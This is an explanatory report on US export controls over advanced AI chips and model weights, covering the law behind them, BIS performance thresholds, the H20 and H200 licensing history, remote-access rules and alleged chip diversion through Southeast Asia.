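# US export controls on AI chips and frontier models, and how China and other countries see them

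## What do US export controls on AI cover, and what law are they based on?

Export controls are government rules on what people may send abroad, where, and to whom. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 it extended them to the advanced chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, is in charge of the chip controls. In June 2026 the government went beyond chips and ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. In November BIS began to require licenses for chips in some foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

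### The chip, the rented chip and the model

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, which are numbers set during training. The developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. Using the finished model is called inference, and each answer requires a new calculation with those weights. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable available at a given time) takes so much computation that developers spread it over many thousands of chips for weeks or months. A single answer takes far less, but a popular service answers millions of people a day, and an AI agent may run for hours on one task. A shortage of chips therefore limits both how capable a model a company can train and how many customers it can serve.

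A government can restrict the chip, remote access to the chip, or the model. The chip is the easiest to police because it is a physical object that has to cross a border. Remote access means renting a chip's computing power. For example, a company in Shanghai can send its data to a data center in Malaysia and get back a trained model without any hardware entering China. A developer can share a model by handing over the weights, a computer file that the recipient can copy at will, or by offering hosted access, in which users send questions over the internet and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

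The governing law is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote with goods and know-how in mind. The Act, contained in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), defines an "item" as "a commodity, software, or technology". It defines an export as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the country, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Shipping chips to Shanghai easily fits that definition, as does sending a file of model weights there. Renting out computing power fits badly, because the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results. Access to a hosted model fits badly too, because the user receives answers but no weights or source code. Much of the legal improvisation of 2026 comes from this mismatch.

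### From the statute to the license

The 2018 Act directs the president to control exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and changes of user or use within a foreign country. It applies to foreigners as well as Americans. The president acts mainly through the Secretary of Commerce. BIS implements the Act through detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

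According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover everything located in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign goods with enough controlled American content, usually more than 25 percent of the value, or 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. Selling something "subject to the EAR" may require a license, but does not always. The rules exclude software and technology that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction, so model weights that a developer posts on the internet on those terms are ordinarily outside the bureau's authority.

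BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished equipment. Computers containing these chips are listed under 4A090. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99, and exporters can ship most EAR99 goods to most places without a license.

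Whether an export needs a license depends on its destination as well as the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into Country Groups. The most relevant here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. In its October chip rule, BIS (2023) required licenses for exports to D:5, Macau and most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which it lists for other security reasons. The rule also considers where a buyer's parent company is headquartered, so a Frankfurt subsidiary of a Beijing company does not get the favorable treatment that a German buyer would.

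The controls also depend on the buyer. The Entity List names people and organizations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says are "reasonably believed to be involved" in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Exporters need a license to send a listed party the items its entry specifies. Officials from several departments decide who goes on the list (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The same 2025 rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. BIS suspended that extension in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

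Other controls, called end-use controls, depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, for certain supercomputers, and for military users in China and some other countries. Under these controls, even an ordinary product can need a license.

American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, but plants in Taiwan make them, and many never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad is still subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software. It is also subject if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Since advanced chip plants everywhere depend on American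 tools, the rule in practice covers nearly every advanced AI chip.

BIS once applied the same logic to models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing across the world and created a new classification number, 4E091, for model weights. The direct product provision for 4E091 covers weights produced abroad with controlled chips, regardless of destination. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the weight control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones.

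The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would rescind it, but a year later it had not rescinded it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule "remains legally in effect". The rule's control on model weights was therefore still law in the spring of 2026, although enforcement officers had orders not to enforce it.

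### One shipment

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders a thousand top-end AI chips from a designer in California. A plant in Taiwan makes the chips, and the designer plans to ship them straight from there.

1. **Jurisdiction.** The chips will never enter the United States, but the plant uses American machines and software. Under the foreign direct product rule they are subject to the EAR.
2. **Classification.** The designer compares the chip's performance with the thresholds on the control list and finds that it is a 3A090 item. A much weaker chip might have escaped with a less restrictive number.
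3. **Destination.** China is in D:5, so the sale needs a license unless an exception applies. BIS has created some exceptions for lesser chips, but this one does not qualify.
4. **Buyer and use.** The designer checks the customer against the Entity List and asks what the chips are for. If several controls apply at once, BIS judges the application under all of them.
5. **Application.** The designer applies to BIS, which consults other departments. Congress has stated, without making it binding, that a decision should generally take no more than 30 days.
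6. **Decision.** BIS applies a license review policy, the standard for judging that kind of application. Its 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to D:5 countries and a presumption of approval for most other destinations. Between the two lies case-by-case review, which BIS has used since the winter of 2025–26 for certain chips bound for China, among them Nvidia's H200.

If the Shanghai company instead rents time on the same chips in a Malaysian data center, shipping them to Malaysia can require a license for two reasons under the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.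 BIS also created an end-use control on chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS therefore regulates remote access by treating the rental as a use of the chip, and the license requirement applies to the chip.

### Deemed exports, "is informed" letters and interim final rules

Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States can count under US law as a "deemed export". For example, if a Chinese engineer working in California on a temporary visa reads controlled source code, that is an export to China. BIS determines the destination country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, green card holders and certain protected people, such as refugees, are not "foreign persons" and need no license. The rule does not cover object code,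 the machine-readable form of a program, so it probably doesn't cover a foreign employee who only queries a hosted model.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. If the letter arrives while the goods are in transit, the exporter must stop the shipment until it has a license. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), an article in the online law journal Just Security, reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The government does not publish them, and they often come before a public rule.

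One provision of the 2018 Act lets Commerce tell individual companies that they need a license to export, and it does not mention weapons. A separate provision covers support for weapons of mass destruction. Just Security describes the power more narrowly, as one over activities that may involve such weapons. The difference matters for the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. The government did not disclose the order's legal basis, but according to Just Security it was most likely the 2018 Act.

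Most of the big chip rules have been interim final rules. US agencies ordinarily publish a proposal, take comments and then decide. With an interim final rule, the agency puts the rule into force first and invites comments afterwards, which the 2018 Act allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to do. When companies complained that they had had no time to prepare for the October 2022 rule, BIS answered in a 2023 document that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers "substantial time" to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. That is a fair answer, but the practice means that BIS learns of its mistakes after a rule is in force, and it conceded in the same document that it had expected some unintended effects.

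### What officials want the controls to achieve

The original justification for the controls was military. BIS wrote in 2023 that advanced chips, and the AI models trained on them, could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It presented the controls as narrow measures that would not "unduly interfere with commercial trade". According to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, insisted that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, as long as the chips were below the top tier.

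Keeping a lead in AI is a wider aim, because it also concerns Chinese companies with no military customers. It has some basis in the 2018 Act, in which Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. By May 2025 Commerce was speaking of the need to "maintain global AI dominance". Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, made a commercial argument for staying ahead when he defended the sale of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. He said the idea was to "keep one step ahead of what they can build" so that the Chinese keep buying American chips.

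Officials also want American technology to spread. In 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, promised to share it with "trusted foreign countries around the world" while keeping it from adversaries (quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). BIS's announcement of its remote access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the country to both protecting national security and "promoting the global adoption of American technology."

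These aims conflict. Selling a chip to a Chinese company earns money for an American one and takes a sale from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, but it also adds to the computing power Chinese developers use to train rival models. A license requirement strict enough to stop chips from being diverted to China through Malaysia or Brazil also makes American technology harder to buy in countries where the US government wants it to spread.

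Trade attorney Thomas Howell argues in *Export Controls*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the government has also used the controls to raise revenue, steer industry and bargain in trade talks. The 2018 Act provides some support for bargaining, since it allows controls that significantly further American foreign policy. But Congress did not list raising revenue among the purposes of the controls, and it barred the government from charging any fee in connection with a license application. In August 2025, the government asked Nvidia and its rival AMD for 15 percent of their chip sales in China in exchange for licenses, which is hard to reconcile with the Act.

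## Which American chips may be sold to China, and how have the terms changed?

Since January 2026, American companies have been able to apply to sell AI chips to China that are up to roughly as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024. BIS judges those applications case by case and presumes denial for anything stronger, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. BIS set its first limit in October 2022, tightened it a year later, and tightened it again for a single chip in April 2025. The Trump administration began loosening the limits that summer, and by the winter BIS was ready to license chips more than three times as powerful as the 2022 limit.

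### How BIS measures a chip

BIS sorts AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Most of an AI chip's work consists of these operations. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, and the speeds on a manufacturer's data sheet usually include this doubling already. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number.

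Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,800. The chip runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same. A manufacturer therefore can't make a chip look weaker by quoting its speed on longer numbers. The China-market H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, or 15 percent of the H100's.

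In 2023 BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits). Without a density limit, a buyer could replace one forbidden large chip with several permitted small ones. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. Nvidia makes the H20 from a die of the same size with much of its computing capacity disabled, which lowers its density to 2.9.

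### The A800, the H800 and the H20

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). BIS had not yet coined the term TPP, but the calculation was the same. The thresholds were just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the day, which has a TPP of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 GB/s.

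Nvidia had to get under only one of the thresholds, so it lowered the link speed. Within weeks it was offering the A800, an A100 with the link slowed to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it slowed the H100's link to make the H800, which kept the H100's full TPP. A slower link slows training when thousands of chips work on one model, because they constantly exchange partial results. But engineers can arrange the work to avoid much of the delay, and a job that fits on a few chips hardly slows down.

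BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link test. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the new entry on its control list as a simplification. The entry has two bands:

- The upper band takes in chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more. For these BIS presumed denial.
- The lower band takes in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A company selling data-center chips in this band could notify BIS in advance and ship them if BIS did not object.

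The A800 and H800 fell in the upper band, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20. The H20's TPP is 32 below the lower band and its density is slightly under 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it to China without seeking permission. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to fall below her thresholds, she would control it the next day, but the H20 stayed on sale for more than a year.

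Nvidia's main chips compare as follows, in round figures for the fastest version of each:

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

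The last column shows memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its memory, which neither the 2022 nor the 2023 thresholds measured. Nvidia gave the H20 less computing power than the H100 but faster memory.

Memory speed matters for inference because a model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read all of them about 57 times a second, which limits a single answer to about 57 tokens a second. The limit for an H100 is about 48, so the H20 is faster at this task even though it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. It is also far better for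 training. Still, once developers began to build models that reason at length before they answer, the H20 was worth much more than one would expect from its TPP.

### From a ban on the H20 to a share of its sales

In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a license for the H20. BIS imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter rather than a public rule. It also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Nvidia warned that it might have to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

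The ban lasted three months. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration quietly assured Nvidia in July that it could resume shipments. In August the administration set the price at 15 percent of sales in China. President Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down.

The revenue share never had a clear legal form. The 2018 Act bars license fees, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15 percent or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying H20s, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

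### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, a few weeks after a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the United States would receive 25 percent of the proceeds, a payment Trump called a tariff. Nvidia still could not sell its Blackwell chips there.

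The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips sold to buyers in China or Macau. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000, and the rule adds a limit on total memory bandwidth, which must be below 6,500 GB/s. BIS named two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above it. The B200 far exceeds both limits.

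Applicants must meet a list of conditions to get case-by-case review, and even then approval is not guaranteed. Applications that don't meet the conditions still face a presumption of denial.

1. **An American market.** The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The applicant reports how many units it has shipped to American customers, gives the chip's specifications, and explains any change in them since launch.
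2. **American supply.** The applicant certifies that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips. It also certifies that chip plants will not divert to China capacity that they would otherwise use for similar or better chips for American users.
3. **A volume cap.** Exports of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the applicant has shipped to customers for use in the United States since launch. The rule's introduction counts this in products and the regulation itself in aggregate TPP, which for a single model comes to the same thing. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could send China 500,000.
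4. **No military or blacklisted users.** The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, to weapons programs or to parties on the Entity List. None of these may have remote access to the chips either.
5. **Customer screening.** The buyer describes the "know your customer" procedures by which it will keep out forbidden remote users. The applicant passes the description to BIS.
6. **Named remote users.** The applicant lists the intended renters of the computing power that are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or have a parent company there.
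7. **Limits on trained models.** If the buyer rents out computing power, it must not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to any user whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Nor may it give a forbidden party remote access to an algorithm trained on them.
8. **Physical security.** The applicant describes how the buyer will guard the chips.
9. **Testing in the United States.** Before export, an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm the specifications of every shipment. It may test a sample and may have no financial stake in the deal.

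BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more license applications a year.

On January 14, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, exempting those that stay in the country for American data centers and most other domestic uses. The rule does not mention the duty, but it helps explain how the duty works. H200s made in Taiwan would not normally pass through the United States on their way to China. But the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will deny licenses for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China. The seller therefore has to bring the chips into the United States, pay the duty and have them tested before sending them to China. This lets the government collect its 25 percent without taxing exports, which solves a legal problem but has no obvious connection to national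 security.

### What BIS approved and what reached China

For months almost no H200s reached China. In February 2026 the official in charge of export enforcement told a House committee that China had received none, according to Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026).

Kessler, the head of BIS, appeared before the same committee on July 14. His prepared statement, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, says the bureau's mission is to safeguard "the crown jewels of the American economy". Asked about the H200, he said shipments had begun but were trivial. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reports that he described a "very small quantity", counting both mainland China and Hong Kong. Legis1, a news service covering Congress, reports that BIS had by then approved about $10 billion in H200 licenses.

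Kessler's answer wasn't reassuring, because the main obstacle was Beijing's import restrictions, not BIS. In November a House committee disclosed that the US government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). If all of them had been H200s, their combined TPP would have equaled that of about six million H20s. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote in August that the American licenses by most accounts allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

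Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. The story also says that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, and an H200 costs several times that. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales to China or one of the numbers is wrong.

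On November 17 Colette Kress, who was standing in as Nvidia's chief executive after Huang's resignation five days earlier, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang returned on November 23, but Nvidia has not announced any new shipments since. The January rule remains in force, so the halt is Nvidia's own decision, and the company could apply for licenses again at any time.

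Officials and lawmakers in Washington disagree about whether to tighten the restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees no need to, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). At a hearing on December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

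Blackwell chips remain under a presumption of denial, but guidance that BIS issued on May 31 appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained by smuggling or through loopholes, according to Legis1. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, challenged Kessler over the guidance at the July hearing.

### Do the terms fit together?

The terms are plainly inconsistent in places. In April 2025 the government treated the H20 as too dangerous to sell freely. Eight months later it agreed to allow sales of a chip with nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) and 20 percent more memory bandwidth, though neither chip had changed. Nvidia had moved on to Blackwell in the meantime and has now begun to ship Rubin, so the decisions could be defended as a policy of staying a fixed distance ahead. But the January rule's ceilings do not rise as Nvidia's newest products improve, and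 BIS did not explain why the right distance should be one generation rather than two.

Oddly, the rule is stricter on Chinese companies' data centers abroad than on those in China. BIS can review an application to send H200s to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in Beijing case by case, but it presumes denial if the chips are for ByteDance's own data center in Malaysia. The rule gives no reason for this difference, even though American officials can inspect a building in Malaysia more easily than one in China, where the Chinese government has to agree to each visit.

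The volume cap has a similar weakness. It limits China's allowance for each eligible model to half of that model's American sales, which are a poor guide to how much computing power China could safely have. The H200 sold very well in America, so its allowance is large, and any other eligible model adds its own allowance. The cap does have one useful effect, perhaps by accident. Nvidia could not use this route to sell another chip built only for China, as the H800 was, because a chip with no American sales would have no allowance.

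The assurance on chip plants is less reliable when chips are scarce. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the H200 with a process closely related to the one it uses for Blackwell. As long as customers want more chips than TSMC can make, a wafer used to make H200s for China could have been used to make chips for an American buyer. An exporter can honestly sign the certificate for chips already in a warehouse, but hardly for a large new production run.

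The rule is also stricter about the product than about the buyer. An independent laboratory verifies that the chip is an H200, though Nvidia has little reason to misstate this. It is harder to verify who will use the chip, and for that BIS relies on lists and procedures that the buyer supplies, although it promises to check them "using any methods it deems appropriate".

The military condition shows how much depends on definitions. According to CNA, some of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military. That need not breach the rule, because BIS applies its own definition of a military user and the Pentagon's list is a separate legal instrument. A company can be "military" in one department and a civilian customer in another. (The State Department objected to some of the licenses.)

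Alibaba is among the approved buyers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that BIS added one of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiaries to the Entity List in November. Under the fourth condition, Alibaba would now have to prevent that subsidiary from using its H200s. Alibaba also runs a large cloud business and has released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Taken literally, the seventh condition would stop it from releasing the weights of a model trained on licensed chips, because the people who download them are not listed on any application. It is hard to imagine how BIS would enforce this inside China.

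### Sell or deny?

The simplest argument for selling chips to China, that the revenue helps American companies pay for the expensive work of designing the next generation, is weak at present. Huang estimated in 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia. But in the quarter when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips, those sales made up only about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue. The duty on them would have brought the government at most about $600 million. And while demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers or use the capacity to make a better product.

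Huang's stronger argument is about software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retune a lot of code. As long as Chinese developers use Nvidia, their work improves the American platform and Huawei struggles to attract them. If the US cuts them off, he argues, they will make the one-time effort to switch and then build up a rival that other countries can buy too. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang as saying in April that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country".

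Supporters of denial answer that Beijing has already decided to replace American chips and that better terms won't change that. It held back most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, apparently to protect demand for Chinese chips. If so, China will take only as many American chips as it needs until its own can replace them, and the sales won't make it dependent on the United States in the long run. Huang's side can reply that Chinese companies clearly want the chips, and that every H200 Beijing lets in keeps some engineers on CUDA for a few more years. Both arguments may be right, since Beijing and the companies want different things.

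The argument for denying licenses is that Chinese companies design capable chips, but Chinese plants can't make enough of them. Kessler told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. The licenses for nearly 900,000 American chips in six months cover more than four times that number. The shortage also weakens the claim that American sales take business from Huawei. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to a Chinese data center adds to China's supply instead of replacing a Huawei chip.

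Supporters of sales can fairly answer that Kessler's figure is well over a year old and left out China's other chipmakers, and that he himself warned in the same testimony that China was "catching up quickly". The scarcity argument weakens as China brings more plants into production, and demand that American companies leave unmet gives Chinese ones a reason to build more. The whole dispute probably depends on how fast that is happening. If Chinese output will remain far below demand for five years, blocking sales would deny China a great deal of computing power at little cost, but if the gap closes in two, the United States will have given up the market for a short delay.

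Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The White House's top technology adviser defended the sales in his own testimony. Huang has argued that the Chinese army would not want to depend on American chips that Washington could cut off. That may be true of weapons in the field, but the argument is less persuasive for training, because a trained model no longer needs the chips it was trained on, and a civilian company can give the finished weights to the army.

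Defenders of the sales could also point to how few chips had arrived. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favors tight controls, disputed this defense two days after Kessler's testimony. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) argues that small sales are a serious risk too, and notes that Kessler had left open the possibility of more. FDD's case is stronger. The small number would be a good defense if the policy kept it small, but the policy allowed hundreds of thousands of chips, and Beijing could have let them in whenever it chose.

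Refusing to sell China a chip has never entirely denied it that chip's computing power, though both camps tend to assume it does. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips. American companies need a license to sell those chips to China, and BIS presumes it will refuse one. An export lawyer cited by Technopolis News thinks the training may have taken place in data centers outside China.

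## How do Chinese companies use American chips outside China, and what do the rules now say?

A Chinese company that can't import Blackwell chips can still use them by buying them through a subsidiary abroad, renting them from a foreign data center, or obtaining chips smuggled into China. Smuggling has been illegal all along. Buying through a subsidiary has required a license since November 2023, although for about a year exporters had some reason to doubt that it did. Under the usual reading of the law, renting was unrestricted until BIS's remote access rule took effect on November 19, 2026.

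### Subsidiaries, rentals and smugglers

A Chinese company that owns a data center in Malaysia has nearly as much control over its computing as it would at home. It runs the machines itself, keeps its data private and can train a model for months without asking permission. Buying the chips is harder, because the seller has to know who the buyer is, and a subsidiary's parent company is usually easy to identify.

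Chinese companies can also rent chips instead of buying them. In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The 2009 opinion came years before anyone rented thousands of chips to train a language model.

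CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, got access to Nvidia's A100 through cloud services and other third parties even though the US had blacklisted it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

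Many people in Washington thought BIS lacked the power to stop this. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise, 2026) warned cloud companies to expect more scrutiny of foreign customers and a need to document individual transactions. In November, BIS acted under the powers it already had.

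Smugglers typically need a buyer outside China who looks legitimate. The buyer might order servers for a data center in Southeast Asia and then ship them to China. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in the spring of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The goods included B200s, some apparently in ready-built racks. Some of the buyers are on American blacklists, including universities whose purchases Yang (2026) traced in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

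### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a cloud-computing company in Singapore. In three years it went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN investigation summarized in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Such growth is suspicious but isn't a crime, and demand for rented chips rose so sharply in those years that a company that bought early could grow very fast honestly.

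On November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments published an account of their investigation into Megaspeed, which they began in 2024 over possible breaches of export controls, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia asked for sales records and put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That year, American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive. Singapore's police found no offense but warned her and barred her from returning to the country, and investigations continue.

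It is still only an allegation that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The Information, a technology news site, says the two Huangs' ties led to more than $7 billion in Nvidia sales to China. Outlook India's *Alice Huang's Associate Li Ming Emerges In Alleged Nvidia Chip Diversion Network* (2026) links Megaspeed to other companies through one of Alice Huang's associates. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that on December 8 the US government announced charges against a Chinese chief executive accused of working with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia servers to China. No court has yet tested the indictment.

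Megaspeed denies all the allegations and still relies on a December 2025 statement, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). According to the statement, BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all inspected the company's sites within six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia has said the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Singapore's authorities have confirmed an investigation into corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

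The inspections deserve some weight, because a server that an inspector finds in a Malaysian data center is not in China. But a one-day visit can't account for servers that a company never installed there or moved later, and it reveals little about who is using the machines over the internet. By the government's account, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in the same year that Nvidia says it debunked the allegations. That is a little awkward for Nvidia, though it may have stopped simply out of caution.

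Whether Megaspeed broke the law depends on where it kept its chips. Since 2009, BIS had treated renting chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies as lawful. Sending the same chips to Shenzhen without a license would have been illegal, even though a Chinese developer might have trained the same model either way.

### How much computing power?

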